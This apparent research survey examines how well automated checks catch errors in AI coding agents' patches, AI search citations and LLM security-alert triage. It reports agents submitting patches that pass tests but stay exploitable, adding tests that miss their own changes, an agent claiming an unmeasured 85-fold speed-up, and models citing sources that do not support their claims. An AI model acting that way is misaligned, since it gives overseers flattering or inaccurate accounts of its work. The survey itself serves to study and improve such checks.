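The best agents roughly halved the share of passing patches that were wrong, from 38% to about 20%, while the weakest did not reduce it at all. Each combination ran only once, so differences of a few patches could be due to chance.

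The reviewers sorted the 145 wrong patches by cause, and some had more than one. The largest group, 55 patches, changed how the program behaved in normal use. For example, several agents added a sensible check for missing data but made the function return early, skipping work it should have done. In 38 cases the patch treated the symptom, as in mruby, and in 28 it added a check that was too weak. In a Wireshark challenge, many agents kept using the length stated in the packet, which an attacker can set to anything.

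### Whether the tests reach the change

Good tests would have caught many of those changes in behaviour, but tests written for normal use can miss a security hole completely. *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, March 2026) reported on 319 generated patches for 64 Java vulnerabilities. The model wrote each patch from a single prompt, with no tools and no chance to revise. The paper calls the model Gemini 2.0 Flash in the introduction and Gemini 3.0 Flash in the description of the experiment, so it is unclear which produced these results. Each vulnerability came with an exploit test, which attacks the program and passes only if the attack fails.

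| Outcome | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the exploit test and the functional tests | 79 | 24.8% |
| Passes the functional tests but remains exploitable | 33 | 10.3% |
| Stops the exploit but fails functional tests | 1 | 0.3% |
| Fails both | 164 | 51.4% |
| Does not compile | 42 | 13.2% |

A pipeline with only functional tests would have passed 112 patches, 33 of which (29%) would have left the program open to attack. The problem was most common with permission flaws, where 35% of all patches for such flaws worked normally but remained insecure. This is plausible because developers usually test that permitted users can do something and less often test that other users can't. Al-Maamari counts the other 79 patches as fully correct, but no expert reviewed them. Given what manual review found in the AI Cyber Challenge, some of them are probably wrong too.

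Many changes also reach the pipeline without tests of their own. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues studied public pull requests by Codex, Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (July 2026). Of the 4,387 that changed the program itself, 2,211 (50.4%) changed no tests.

This wouldn't matter if the project's existing tests already covered the new code. In the merged Java pull requests, existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines. In Python they ran only 27.0%, and in 1,079 of the 1,664 merged Python pull requests (64.8%) they ran none. In those cases, the tests could pass almost regardless of what the agent had written. The green tick shows that the rest of the program still passes its tests, but a reviewer could easily take it to mean that the change itself was tested.

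Tests that the agent adds can mislead in the same way. Among the pull requests that changed both program and tests, the agent's tests increased coverage of the new lines in only 35.9% of the Java cases and 22.5% of the Python cases. In three-quarters of the Python cases without an increase, the agent had added tests that didn't reach its own changes. Dipongkor and colleagues found that error handling was the least tested kind of code in both languages. Inside blocks that catch errors, 86% of the new lines in Java and 81% in Python were not run by any test. Security fixes often work by rejecting bad input, so they may be tested even less than the averages suggest.

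The coverage figures come from projects with at least ten agent pull requests whose tests the researchers could run, so other projects may differ. The figures also overestimate how much protection the tests provide, because a test can run a line without checking that its result is right.

### Whether maintainers would merge it

Human reviewers can notice problems that tests miss. In March 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 generated patches for the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Nearly all had passed SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades a fix by running tests.

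The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR used that figure to correct for strict or inconsistent reviewing. Even after the correction, the maintainers would have declined about half of the generated patches that passed the tests.

The maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so half is not an error rate. The agents, unlike human contributors, also had no chance to respond to comments, and METR does not claim that they were incapable of producing acceptable patches. Still, the result shows that a benchmark pass rate is a poor estimate of how much of an agent's work a maintainer can accept unchanged.

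Merging a change doesn't prove that its description is accurate. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,262 changes in which six coding agents, including Copilot, Codex and Devin, tried to make software faster. Maintainers had merged 57% of those that were no longer open. The researchers reran 30 merged changes that also modified tests. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, 3 delivered less, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that no test covered.

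One merged change to Cal.com, a scheduling program, shows how a passing test can lend support to a larger claim than it checks. Devin, an AI coding agent, reported that it had cut a calculation from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds, an 85-fold speed-up, and added a test that required the calculation to finish within 2 seconds. One maintainer suggested lowering the limit to 1 second. Another approved the change, and the first merged it about an hour after Devin had opened it. Nobody reported repeating the measurement. With either limit, a passing test would show that the calculation took less than 6 seconds, but the test would also pass if the speed-up were only sixfold.

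Maintainers seem to have judged the agent more than the change. As an agent's track record in a project improved, acceptance of its changes rose from 31–37% to 70%. Merged and rejected changes barely differed in content, descriptions, tests or measurements, except that merged ones deleted a larger share of the lines they touched. Relying on a track record is sensible if it reflects changes that worked, but if it consists of merges that nobody measured, each new merge makes the agent look more reliable without new evidence that it is.

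Rejections are hard to interpret too. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected agent pull requests and found that 126 (35.7%) showed visible signs of technical failure, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 110 were closed for procedural reasons, such as duplicating other work, and the remaining 117 had no clear reason. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 rejected fixes and found that the most common specific reason was that the pull request had been inactive for too long. An agent's merge rate is therefore a weak measure of how often its changes are correct.

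### Which added checks helped

Automatic gates still remove many bad patches with little effort. In Al-Maamari's experiment, compiling the code and running the functional tests would have stopped 207 of the 240 patches that were not fully correct. This would have raised the share of correct patches from 25% to 71%, a multiplier of about 7 by the gate formula. Gates also seem to reject few good patches. When METR's maintainers looked at patches that had failed the benchmark's tests, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues.

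But Al-Maamari's model could not run the code or try again, so it left many crude mistakes for the gates to catch. An agent that revises until it passes has already removed most of these mistakes, so its patches need different kinds of checks as well as more of the existing kind.

PatchBench measures what two such additions contribute. It contains 213 tasks in C and C++ and tested 11 agents, including Codex and Claude Code. More than 97% of the patches from the three best agents passed when tested with one crashing input. Between 75% and 82% passed when tested with several related inputs from a fuzzer (a program that generates large numbers of test inputs). Only about half also passed the last stage, which ran the project's unit tests and compared the program's results on harmless inputs with those of a correctly repaired version. Averaged over all 11 agents, testing with the single input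 made the success rate look 1.83 times as high as it was.

The benchmark selects flaws whose proper fix lies outside the functions in the crash report, so superficial patches fail more often here than they would on an ordinary mix of flaws. A company with a new flaw also has no correctly repaired version to compare its patch with. It could check the patched program against the old one on harmless inputs, where the results should match. That would expose an early return that skips necessary work, but not a wrong answer that the old program also gave.

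The seven teams in the AI Cyber Challenge used similar checks in complete systems. All of them used GPT and Claude models available in August 2025, and all but 42-b3yond-6ug also ran the project's own tests.

| Team | Patches scored | Correct | Crashing inputs replayed before submission | Further checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shellphish | 11 | 100% | Up to 20 | Review by a model, five minutes of fuzzing |
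| Team Atlanta | 37 | 84% | All available | Review by a model |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 79% | Up to 15 | None |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 75% | All available | None |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 33% | One | None |
| Theori | 63 | 32% | All available | None |
| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 23% | Up to 5 | Review by a model and 25 seconds of fuzzing, only for patches without a crashing input |

Zhang and colleagues, several of whom belonged to Team Atlanta, point out that the more accurate systems replayed several crashing inputs, fuzzed the patched program or had a model review the patch. The table supports this only loosely. Theori replayed every input it had and still got two-thirds of its patches wrong. Shellphish's perfect score rests on 11 patches, and a system that is right 80% of the time would get 11 out of 11 about once in 12 attempts. Nobody has run the same system with and without each check, so it is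 unclear from the competition how much each one contributed.

A system's accuracy may depend as much on which flaws it tries to patch as on how it checks the finished patches. Lacrosse, Theori and Fuzzing Brain had the lowest accuracy, and only their systems tried to patch suspected flaws without first producing a crash. Without a crash, there is nothing to replay to test the patch, and the flaw may not exist. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of Theori's and Fuzzing Brain's errors to bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges, probably because their systems generated many patches in parallel without removing duplicates. Both explanations could be true, but the published totals don't separate their effects.

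Comparing several patches for the same flaw also helped. Team Atlanta collected patches from different agents that had passed automatic validation and asked GPT-5.3 Codex to choose the one most likely to be correct. The model received no new test results, only a warning that some patches might be wrong. On the vulnerabilities where at least one agent had produced a wrong patch, its choices were nearly always better than those of any single agent, and otherwise they tied with the best one. Three candidates worked about as well as ten. A superficial patch seems easier to recognize beside one that corrects the cause. The comparison can only find a correct patch if at least one agent has produced one, and on 67 of PatchBench's 213 tasks, none of the 11 agents did.

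## Generated answers built on retrieved sources

An automated pipeline can test a patch by running it. Claims about medicine or history can't be tested this way, so systems that answer questions about these subjects offer citations instead. A citation lets readers check a claim, but they can easily mistake it for a sign that the claim has already been checked. In a basic system, the same model writes the claim and chooses the citation, so the citation isn't evidence of an independent check.

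### From the search to the cited sentence

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how search assistants use retrieval-augmented generation. A search engine finds pages likely to contain parts of the answer. The system puts the user's question and the retrieved text into a prompt, and a model writes an answer with citations that link each statement to a source. A deep-research agent searches many times and combines the results in a long report.

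| Step | What it establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The system found pages that match the question | A better source may be missing |
| Ranking | The search engine scored these pages above others | A high score doesn't make a page true |
| Selection of passages | These words appear on the page | The text around them may change their meaning |
| Writing | Nothing new | Anything the model added, reworded or left out |
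| Attachment of citations | The sentence has a link beside it | The linked page may not support the sentence |

Before a system writes its answer, software can reliably check narrow questions, such as whether a page loaded and whether a copied passage appears on it word for word. Copying can still remove context that the passage needs, but this seems fairly rare. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found the problem in 3.8% of the extracts from one deep-research system and 6.4% of those from another.

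The model can give a wrong answer even when the search finds the right source. A New York Times article, republished by the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, describes a search for the year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. Google's AI Overview, the generated summary at the top of the results page, linked to the organization's website, which lists him. Its answer was nevertheless that there was no record of his induction.

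A working link therefore shows that a page exists, not that it supports the sentence citing it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested both in reports by 14 models. Software checked whether each link worked, and a judging model assessed whether the page was on the right subject and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, almost every link worked, but the page supported the facts only 47.7% of the time. In the gate formula, a working link had a multiplier of about 1, so it was almost no evidence of support.

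Checking that the cited page is on the right subject hardly helps either. For GPT-5.4, 93.7% of the cited pages were on the right subject. If that includes every page that supported its sentence, then 88% of the pages that didn't support theirs were on the right subject too. Passing this check therefore multiplies the odds of support by 1 / 0.88, or about 1.14, which raises the chance from 48% to 51%.

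### Four ways a citation can mislead

A cited source may not contain the claim. An AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986. One of the overview's three links led to a Facebook page where Marley's daughter had posted photos of a visit without saying when the museum opened.

The cited source may support only a weaker claim than the one in the answer. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a page puts Ebola's basic reproduction number (the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune) at around 1.5 to 2.0. The answer cites the page for a value of 2.0. The disease and the number both appear on the page, so a reader who glances at it will probably be satisfied.

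The system may have found a cited source after writing the answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) built such a system for an experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. ChatGPT wrote an answer, then software searched the web for that answer and attached the top results. These pages may still support the answer, and a reader can open them to check. But the cit

ations don't show where the answer came from, and a search for a finished answer favours pages that agree with it. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a commercial product works this way. Webb (2026) points out in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that nobody outside Google knows exactly which text its model receives.

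Finally, the source may be wrong. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post that ranked him first among tech journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a championship he had made up. When he searched for the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists a day later, Google's answer accurately represented its source, putting him first and citing his victory.

A reader who checks the cited page closely may find that it lacks the claim or supports only a weaker one, but can't tell whether the answer was based on that page. The check also won't catch an error that appears in both the page and the answer. Most citation audits test only whether the page supports the sentence, so the false claim about Germain's championship would pass.

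### How often the sources support the answers

EBU (2025), the European Broadcasting Union's summary of its study with the BBC, reports that 31% of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news had serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. The full report by EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72% of answers from Google's Gemini, compared with less than 25% for every other assistant.

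Webb's audit tested Google's AI Overviews with questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, ran the audit at the request of the New York Times. One model judged whether each overview answered the question correctly, and Oumi's own model judged whether the cited text supported each claim. In early 2026, when Gemini 3 wrote the overviews, 91% of the 1,609 overviews that Oumi could assess were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. The cited text supported 67% of the individual claims.

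The cited text supported about 68% of the claims in overviews that answered correctly and about half of the claims in those that answered wrongly. Finding that a claim has support therefore multiplies the odds that the overview answered correctly by only about 1.4. An overview can be wrong despite good support because many supported claims only give background. It can also be right without good support, perhaps because the model learned the answer in training.

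Answers may also become less well supported by their sources as they become more accurate. On 158 questions that Oumi could compare, correct answers rose from 89% with Gemini 2 to 94% with Gemini 3. The share of all overviews that were correct but contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The newspaper reported the 37% and 56% as shares of correct answers only, but those shares would be about 42% and 60%.

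Oumi's method probably underestimates support. Oumi gave its judge only the fragment of each page that the link pointed to, so support elsewhere on the page didn't count. Google also objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports that a newer analysis found one claim in nine unsupported, compared with one in three in Oumi's audit. The overviews Oumi audited contained about three claims each, so even at the lower rate, around 30% of them would include at least one unsupported claim if the errors were independent.

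The results for longer reports are generally worse.

| Audit | What it tested | What it counted | Share with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova | Google AI Overviews | Claims | 89% |
| Webb | Google AI Overviews with Gemini 3 | Claims | 67% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Deep-research modes of commercial assistants | Citations | 40–80% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Reports by 11 commercial models | Each sentence paired with each page it cites | 39–77% |
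| Hirsch and colleagues | Reports by three open-source systems | Sentences that need a citation | 7–59% |

These figures measure different things and depend heavily on the choice of test. *DeepResearch Bench*, a set of 100 research tasks, has its own citation test. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), that test put citation accuracy at 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the same set, but no model in their audit exceeded 77%.

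The test was strict. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any the citation wasn't meant to cover. The judge compared each sentence with one page at a time, so a sentence that combined facts from two pages could fail on both. Uncertain cases also counted as failures. Among the commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of support, 76.8%, and GPT-5 Mini the lowest, 38.9%.

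Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used a judging model too, and its verdicts correlated only moderately (0.62) with human judgments on 100 checks. They report that the listed sources did not support 97.5% of the statements in Perplexity's deep-research answers. That figure is hard to reconcile with a citation accuracy of at least 40%, unless the system attached most of its citations to the few supported statements.

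When a model searches more, its citations may support its claims less often. Onweller and colleagues varied the number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's citations that supported their sentences fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. At every limit, at least 92% of links worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models confuse facts from different pages as the material grows. Longer searches may also lead to more detailed reports, which contain more details that could be wrong, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

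### Where deep-research systems lose the source

Hirsch and colleagues traced errors through each step of three open-source multi-agent systems. A searcher finds pages and extracts or summarizes them, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. For each sampled sentence, a judging model checked whether the agent's input supported it and whether the agent had kept the right citations. The judging model's labels matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

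Agents that worked on one document at a time made few mistakes. In MS-Agent, 0.9% of sampled sentences in single-page summaries were wrong, even though the system's smallest model wrote them. In Nvidia's AI-Q, where the searcher summarized all the pages from a search together, the error rate was 62.0%, and in the researcher's notes it was 70.8%. Most of the difficulty seems to begin when agents combine sources.

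In AI-Q's final reports, 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation had one that supported them. About 31% of the errors were hallucinations. If that share applies to all the failures, around 13% of these sentences made claims that the system's own material didn't support, and another 28% or so matched the material but lacked the right citation. The second group is less serious because those sentences may well be true, but a reader can't tell the two groups apart.

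TrajectoryKit, which used the smaller model gpt-oss-20b throughout, failed in a more damaging way. It had adequate citations for only 7.1% of such sentences, and 95% of its errors were hallucinations. It often invented precise statistics and cited sources that didn't contain them. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a common measure of report quality, so good writing didn't indicate sound sourcing.

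Two small changes to AI-Q seemed to improve its citations. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the pages instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. On 50 questions, each change raised the share of adequately cited sentences from about 65% to 70%. The standard errors on these averages are three to four points, so part of the gain could be chance.

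### Claims stronger than their source

The audits above may miss many cases in which a source supports only a weaker claim than the one citing it. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, ForceBench, to test whether judges notice such cases. It contains 198 pairs of claims, and each pair cites a single passage that supports one claim but not a slightly stronger version of it. The benchmark covers five ways of strengthening a claim.

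| What becomes stronger | What the passage supports | What the answer claims |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | A drug is associated with a side effect | The drug causes it |
| Certainty | A treatment may help | It will help |
| Scope | A result in children with one form of prolonged seizure | A result for patients with prolonged seizures generally |
| Time | A figure from a particular date | A current figure |
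| Number | A range | One exact value |

A good judge should score the supported claim higher than the unsupported one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash together failed to do so in 47.2% of cases when asked only whether the passage supported the claim. They failed in 24.5% when asked whether the claim was stronger than the passage warranted. The second prompt worked equally well without its list of five categories to look for, so the improvement came more from the change of question than from the list.

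Comparing the words in the claim and the passage failed in 32.8% of cases, less often than the ordinary prompt. But a tie counts as a failure, and word counts rarely tie. The models had to choose from a few labels, which makes ties more likely, so some of their failures may be pairs in which they rejected both claims.

Wang and colleagues chose the pairs to be difficult, so these rates don't measure how often real answers overstate their sources. They do suggest that an audit will count some overstated claims as supported if it asks its judge only a general question about support. Oumi's narrow fragments and Onweller's strict pairing bias the results in the other direction, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

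*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives some idea of how often models strengthen a claim without being asked. It compares 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles, and counts a text as generalized if it states a result for a whole category without a quantity, puts the result in the present tense or turns it into a recommendation.

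One abstract reported that certain doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease. It left out the doses and the period, and it added a claim that the drug was safe, though the abstract's conclusion didn't mention safety.

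The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and of the summaries of them, contained a generalized conclusion.

| Text | Simple request for a summary | Request that also warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
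| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Warning four of the models against inaccuracies made three of them generalize more. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. The evidence for that finding is weak for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which doubled the number of generalized conclusions. It had only one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5, whose difference from the abstracts was significant.

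Models also generalized more than expert human writers did. In summaries of 100 medical articles, the odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times as high for the models as for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest written for doctors. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that models may overuse statements about whole categories because they treat such statements as more credible than people do.

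The counts measure changes in wording, so they don't show whether the resulting claims are false. Changing "coffee did not increase" to "coffee does not increase" broadens the claim, but the broader claim may be correct. The study's newest models date from early 2025, and all the models were summarizing rather than answering questions with citations. But a cited answer often summarizes its source, so the same change in wording would leave it with a relevant citation that doesn't fully support it.

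### How readers react to citations

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 303 people each asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations linked to search results for the answer, while for others the software chose links at random from those for earlier participants' questions.

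Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. The first citation raised trust only slightly, since people already trusted the uncited answers. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

Answers with random citations were trusted 0.27 points less than answers with valid ones. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust compared with no citations, but by their own estimates the increase was only about 0.13 points, which could easily be chance.

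The lower ratings for random citations are only weak evidence that readers notice some bad citations, which would limit trust laundering. Participants saw only a number in brackets unless they moved the mouse over it to reveal the web address, which they did for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. When they checked a random citation, they rated the answer 7.55 on average. At that rate of checking, these ratings would explain only about a quarter of the 0.27-point difference. The rest must come from answers whose citations nobody checked, so it may reflect chance differences between the groups.

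People gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked, but checking may not have reduced their trust, because they chose when to check and may have done so when they already had doubts. Those who uncovered a random link didn't trust later answers less. The experiment recorded only whether people looked at the address, so we can't tell from it what happens when someone reads the page and finds that it doesn't support the answer.

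Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) observed more natural behaviour in *Search Arena*. Visitors to a public website asked questions, received answers from two unnamed models with web search, and could vote for the one they preferred. The site recorded more than 12,000 votes over seven weeks in spring 2025. Answers with more citations tended to win.

For about 800 conversations, a model classified each cited page as supporting the claim it was cited for, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Miroyan and colleagues then estimated how each type of citation was related to winning. In their statistical model, a one-unit lead on a standardized scale would multiply an answer's odds of winning by about 1.34 for supporting citations (coefficient 0.29) and 1.31 for irrelevant ones (0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

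These figures are correlations, and voters also preferred longer answers, which have room for more citations of every kind. Votes for the better answer also don't measure trust. But if voters had regularly checked the citations and cared about what they found, citations that supported the answer's claims should have had a clear advantage over those that didn't.

The two studies' results may differ because their bad citations differed. Ding's random links came from other people's questions, so the URLs often looked out of place. In *Search Arena*, some irrelevant citations linked to pages on related subjects, and others were attached to claims that departed only slightly from the source. Readers may notice a link to a page on the wrong subject but miss one that doesn't quite support the sentence, and the audits suggest that the second kind is much more common. Neither study separately tested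 how readers react to overstated claims.

Readers judge generated answers better when the system tells them what supports them. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers, one high-quality and one limited-quality, and asked which they trusted more. The workers then saw the same pair with an explanation that showed the source passages, linked each statement to its source, or described what the answer left out. For limited-quality answers, the first two kinds of explanation included a plain statement that the answer had no traceable source.

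Workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. Linking statements to sources changed the most choices from the worse answer to the better one. The improvement resembles the one in LaunderBench, where models rejected weak claims once a label showed how little support they had. Even with explanations, workers failed to choose the better answer in 45% of comparisons. Some preferred an answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice, and some thought questions of opinion didn't need sources.

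Six of the workers made 60% of the judgments, so the results depend heavily on a few people. All the explanations were true, because the experimenters knew how they had produced each answer. A commercial system would have to identify which of its sentences lacked support before warning users, and the models that check for support still make many mistakes.

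## Security alerts investigated and closed by language models

Companies rely on a security operations centre, a team that watches their computers and networks for attacks. Automated rules search the logs and raise alerts, and someone has to decide which ones to investigate. Language models now make some of these decisions. A wrong verdict can remove an alert from the list that people read, whereas a bad citation stays on the page, where a reader may eventually open the link.

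### Correct alerts about harmless activity

In first-level triage, an analyst reads an alert, looks up what else happened around that time, and closes it or escalates it to a more experienced colleague. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) says that analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a negligible fraction are confirmed break-ins. Many of the others are "benign triggers", in which a detection rule correctly matched a suspicious pattern but the activity was legitimate.

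For example, the monitoring system Wazuh has a rule that raises an alert whenever someone logs in to a Dovecot mail server. The alert is excellent evidence that someone logged in, but it doesn't show whether that was the account's owner or a thief with a stolen password. In the alerts that Tsegai and colleagues studied, this rule fired 433 times, and none of the logins belonged to an attack. Its precision for detecting attacks was therefore zero, even though its precision for detecting logins was close to 100%.

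A model that investigates a security alert judges whether the activity was a real threat. If it closes the alert as a false positive, the record lists the rule, time, server and account, all correct, followed by the model's verdict, which looks like another fact from the monitoring system. If engineers then silence rules that produce many "false positives", the model's untested verdicts will change what the detector looks for.

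The two possible mistakes have very different consequences. If the model escalates a harmless login, an analyst loses a few minutes and discovers the mistake. If it closes an alert about a real attack, the attack continues and perhaps nobody looks at the alert again. A team therefore learns about its false alarms through ordinary work but little about its wrong closures. Wrong closures also barely lower overall accuracy, because nearly all alerts are harmless.

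### Five ways to investigate 1,247 alerts

Tsegai and colleagues published the ALERT-BENCH benchmark in October 2026. They fed Wazuh four days of logs recorded on a network under attack and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 were related to the attack. The model gets only the alert and has to decide what to search for, whereas an earlier benchmark, from *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), supplied a recording of network traffic with each alert. The model can look up related alerts, follow a user or network address through the logs, count events and look for unusual patterns. It must then close or escalate the alert and justify the decision.

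The researchers organized the work in five ways, all with the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1.

| Approach | What the model does | Attack alerts missed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each one after seeing the last result | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) |
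| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticizes and revises its own decision | 115 (51.1%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 (70.2%) |

The simplest approach missed the fewest attacks. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert and missed the most.

Although all five approaches used the same model and search tools, they often missed different attacks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were escalated by at least one approach. A team that escalated an alert whenever any of the five did would have missed 26 attack alerts, or 12%, but it would also have sent analysts 143 harmless alerts and paid for five investigations per alert. Self-Consistency takes a majority vote, so it doesn't escalate an attack alert when only one of its three investigations recognizes the attack. Majority voting makes sense only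 if missing an attack is as bad as escalating a harmless alert.

### Why the models closed attack alerts

The investigation records show that the models treated an empty search as a sign of safety. ReAct closed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches found anything, and 30.3% when at least one did. But an empty result shows only that the logs contain no match for that search. The model may have looked at the wrong hour or used the wrong name.

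Across the five approaches, investigations that found nothing led to 937 correct closures and 211 closures of attack alerts, an error rate of 18.4%. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the sample, so closing an alert after empty searches was no better than closing one at random, and its multiplier in the gate formula was about 1. Yet each of these closures followed a search of real logs and came with a written justification.

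The empty searches may not have caused all of these mistakes, because an attack that leaves few traces is hard to search for and to recognize. Still, better evidence-gathering seems to help. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), a Gemma model classified every alert as benign when it had only the alert and the result of one overview search. With a workflow that gathered more evidence, it reached 81% accuracy, and three other models exceeded 90%.

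Asking the model to review its own decisions made them less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. In 74 of the 95 cases the review found no new records, so the model was mostly reinterpreting the same evidence. Most of the new errors were escalations of harmless alerts, which are less serious than missed attacks, but the model also caught six fewer attacks after review. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 decisions and made 132 correct ones wrong. Its review cut the number of attack alerts caught from 121 to 67.

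With ReAct, the models also averaged fewer successful searches before closing an alert (0.92) than before escalating one (1.24), and three of the other approaches showed the same pattern. Some difference is natural, because finding suspicious records leads a model to escalate, but it means the models closed alerts on less evidence even though nobody would review those decisions.

### A redesign that makes closing harder

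Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that splits the work between a language model, which plays three roles, and one piece of ordinary software.

1. The Strategist, a model, reads the alert and requests up to five searches.
2. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs each search and adds the result to a ledger that later steps can extend but not alter. The ledger distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed to run.
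3. The Strategist commits to a verdict and cites the ledger entries that support it.
4. The Adversary, a model with a separate context, receives the verdict and the evidence without the Strategist's reasoning. It checks that the cited facts are in the ledger, and objects if the evidence contradicts the verdict or something important is missing.
5. The Judge, also a model, compares the verdict and the objection with the evidence. It may escalate only on concrete evidence of an attack. It may close only if the evidence explains the activity as harmless or the investigation was complete enough to justify closing. If there is still an important gap, it can order another round of searches, up to a limit of three rounds.

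The models are also instructed that a missed attack is much worse than a needless escalation, and that failing to find related events doesn't show an alert is harmless.

One alert concerned a successful login to Rebecca Blake's mail account. The Strategist found seven logins from one internal address within three minutes and concluded, with a stated confidence of 0.95, that a script was using a stolen password. The Adversary replied that the ledger contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

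AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, more than the 8.5–14.0% sent by the five earlier approaches but close to the 18.0% a perfect system would have sent. Only 12 of the 230 alerts it sent to analysts were harmless. Each alert cost about 11 cents, roughly the same as with Chain-of-Verification.

The adversarial review probably contributed little to the drop in missed attacks. The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts, and in all 31 cases the Strategist had chosen to escalate a harmless alert. The Strategist's first verdicts therefore missed only seven attacks, and the later steps caught none of them. In a smaller experiment with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist alone and the full system each missed four. The full system did reduce the harmless alerts sent to analysts from five to one, but it used more than five times as much text.

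Most of the improvement must come from something about the Strategist, most likely its instructions about empty searches and costs, the way the ledger presents results, or both. Tsegai and colleagues did not test these separately. If the instructions account for most of the improvement, a team could get much of the benefit by rewriting a prompt.

The sample also makes the task unusually easy. Two rules about failed requests to a web server raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A script that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed five attack alerts and sent analysts no false alarms, beating AIDA on both counts. A system could therefore score well here by recognizing one type of alert, without being good at investigation in general. Nobody could have written that script without knowing the answers, and it would be useless on another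 network. The researchers also developed AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same scenario.

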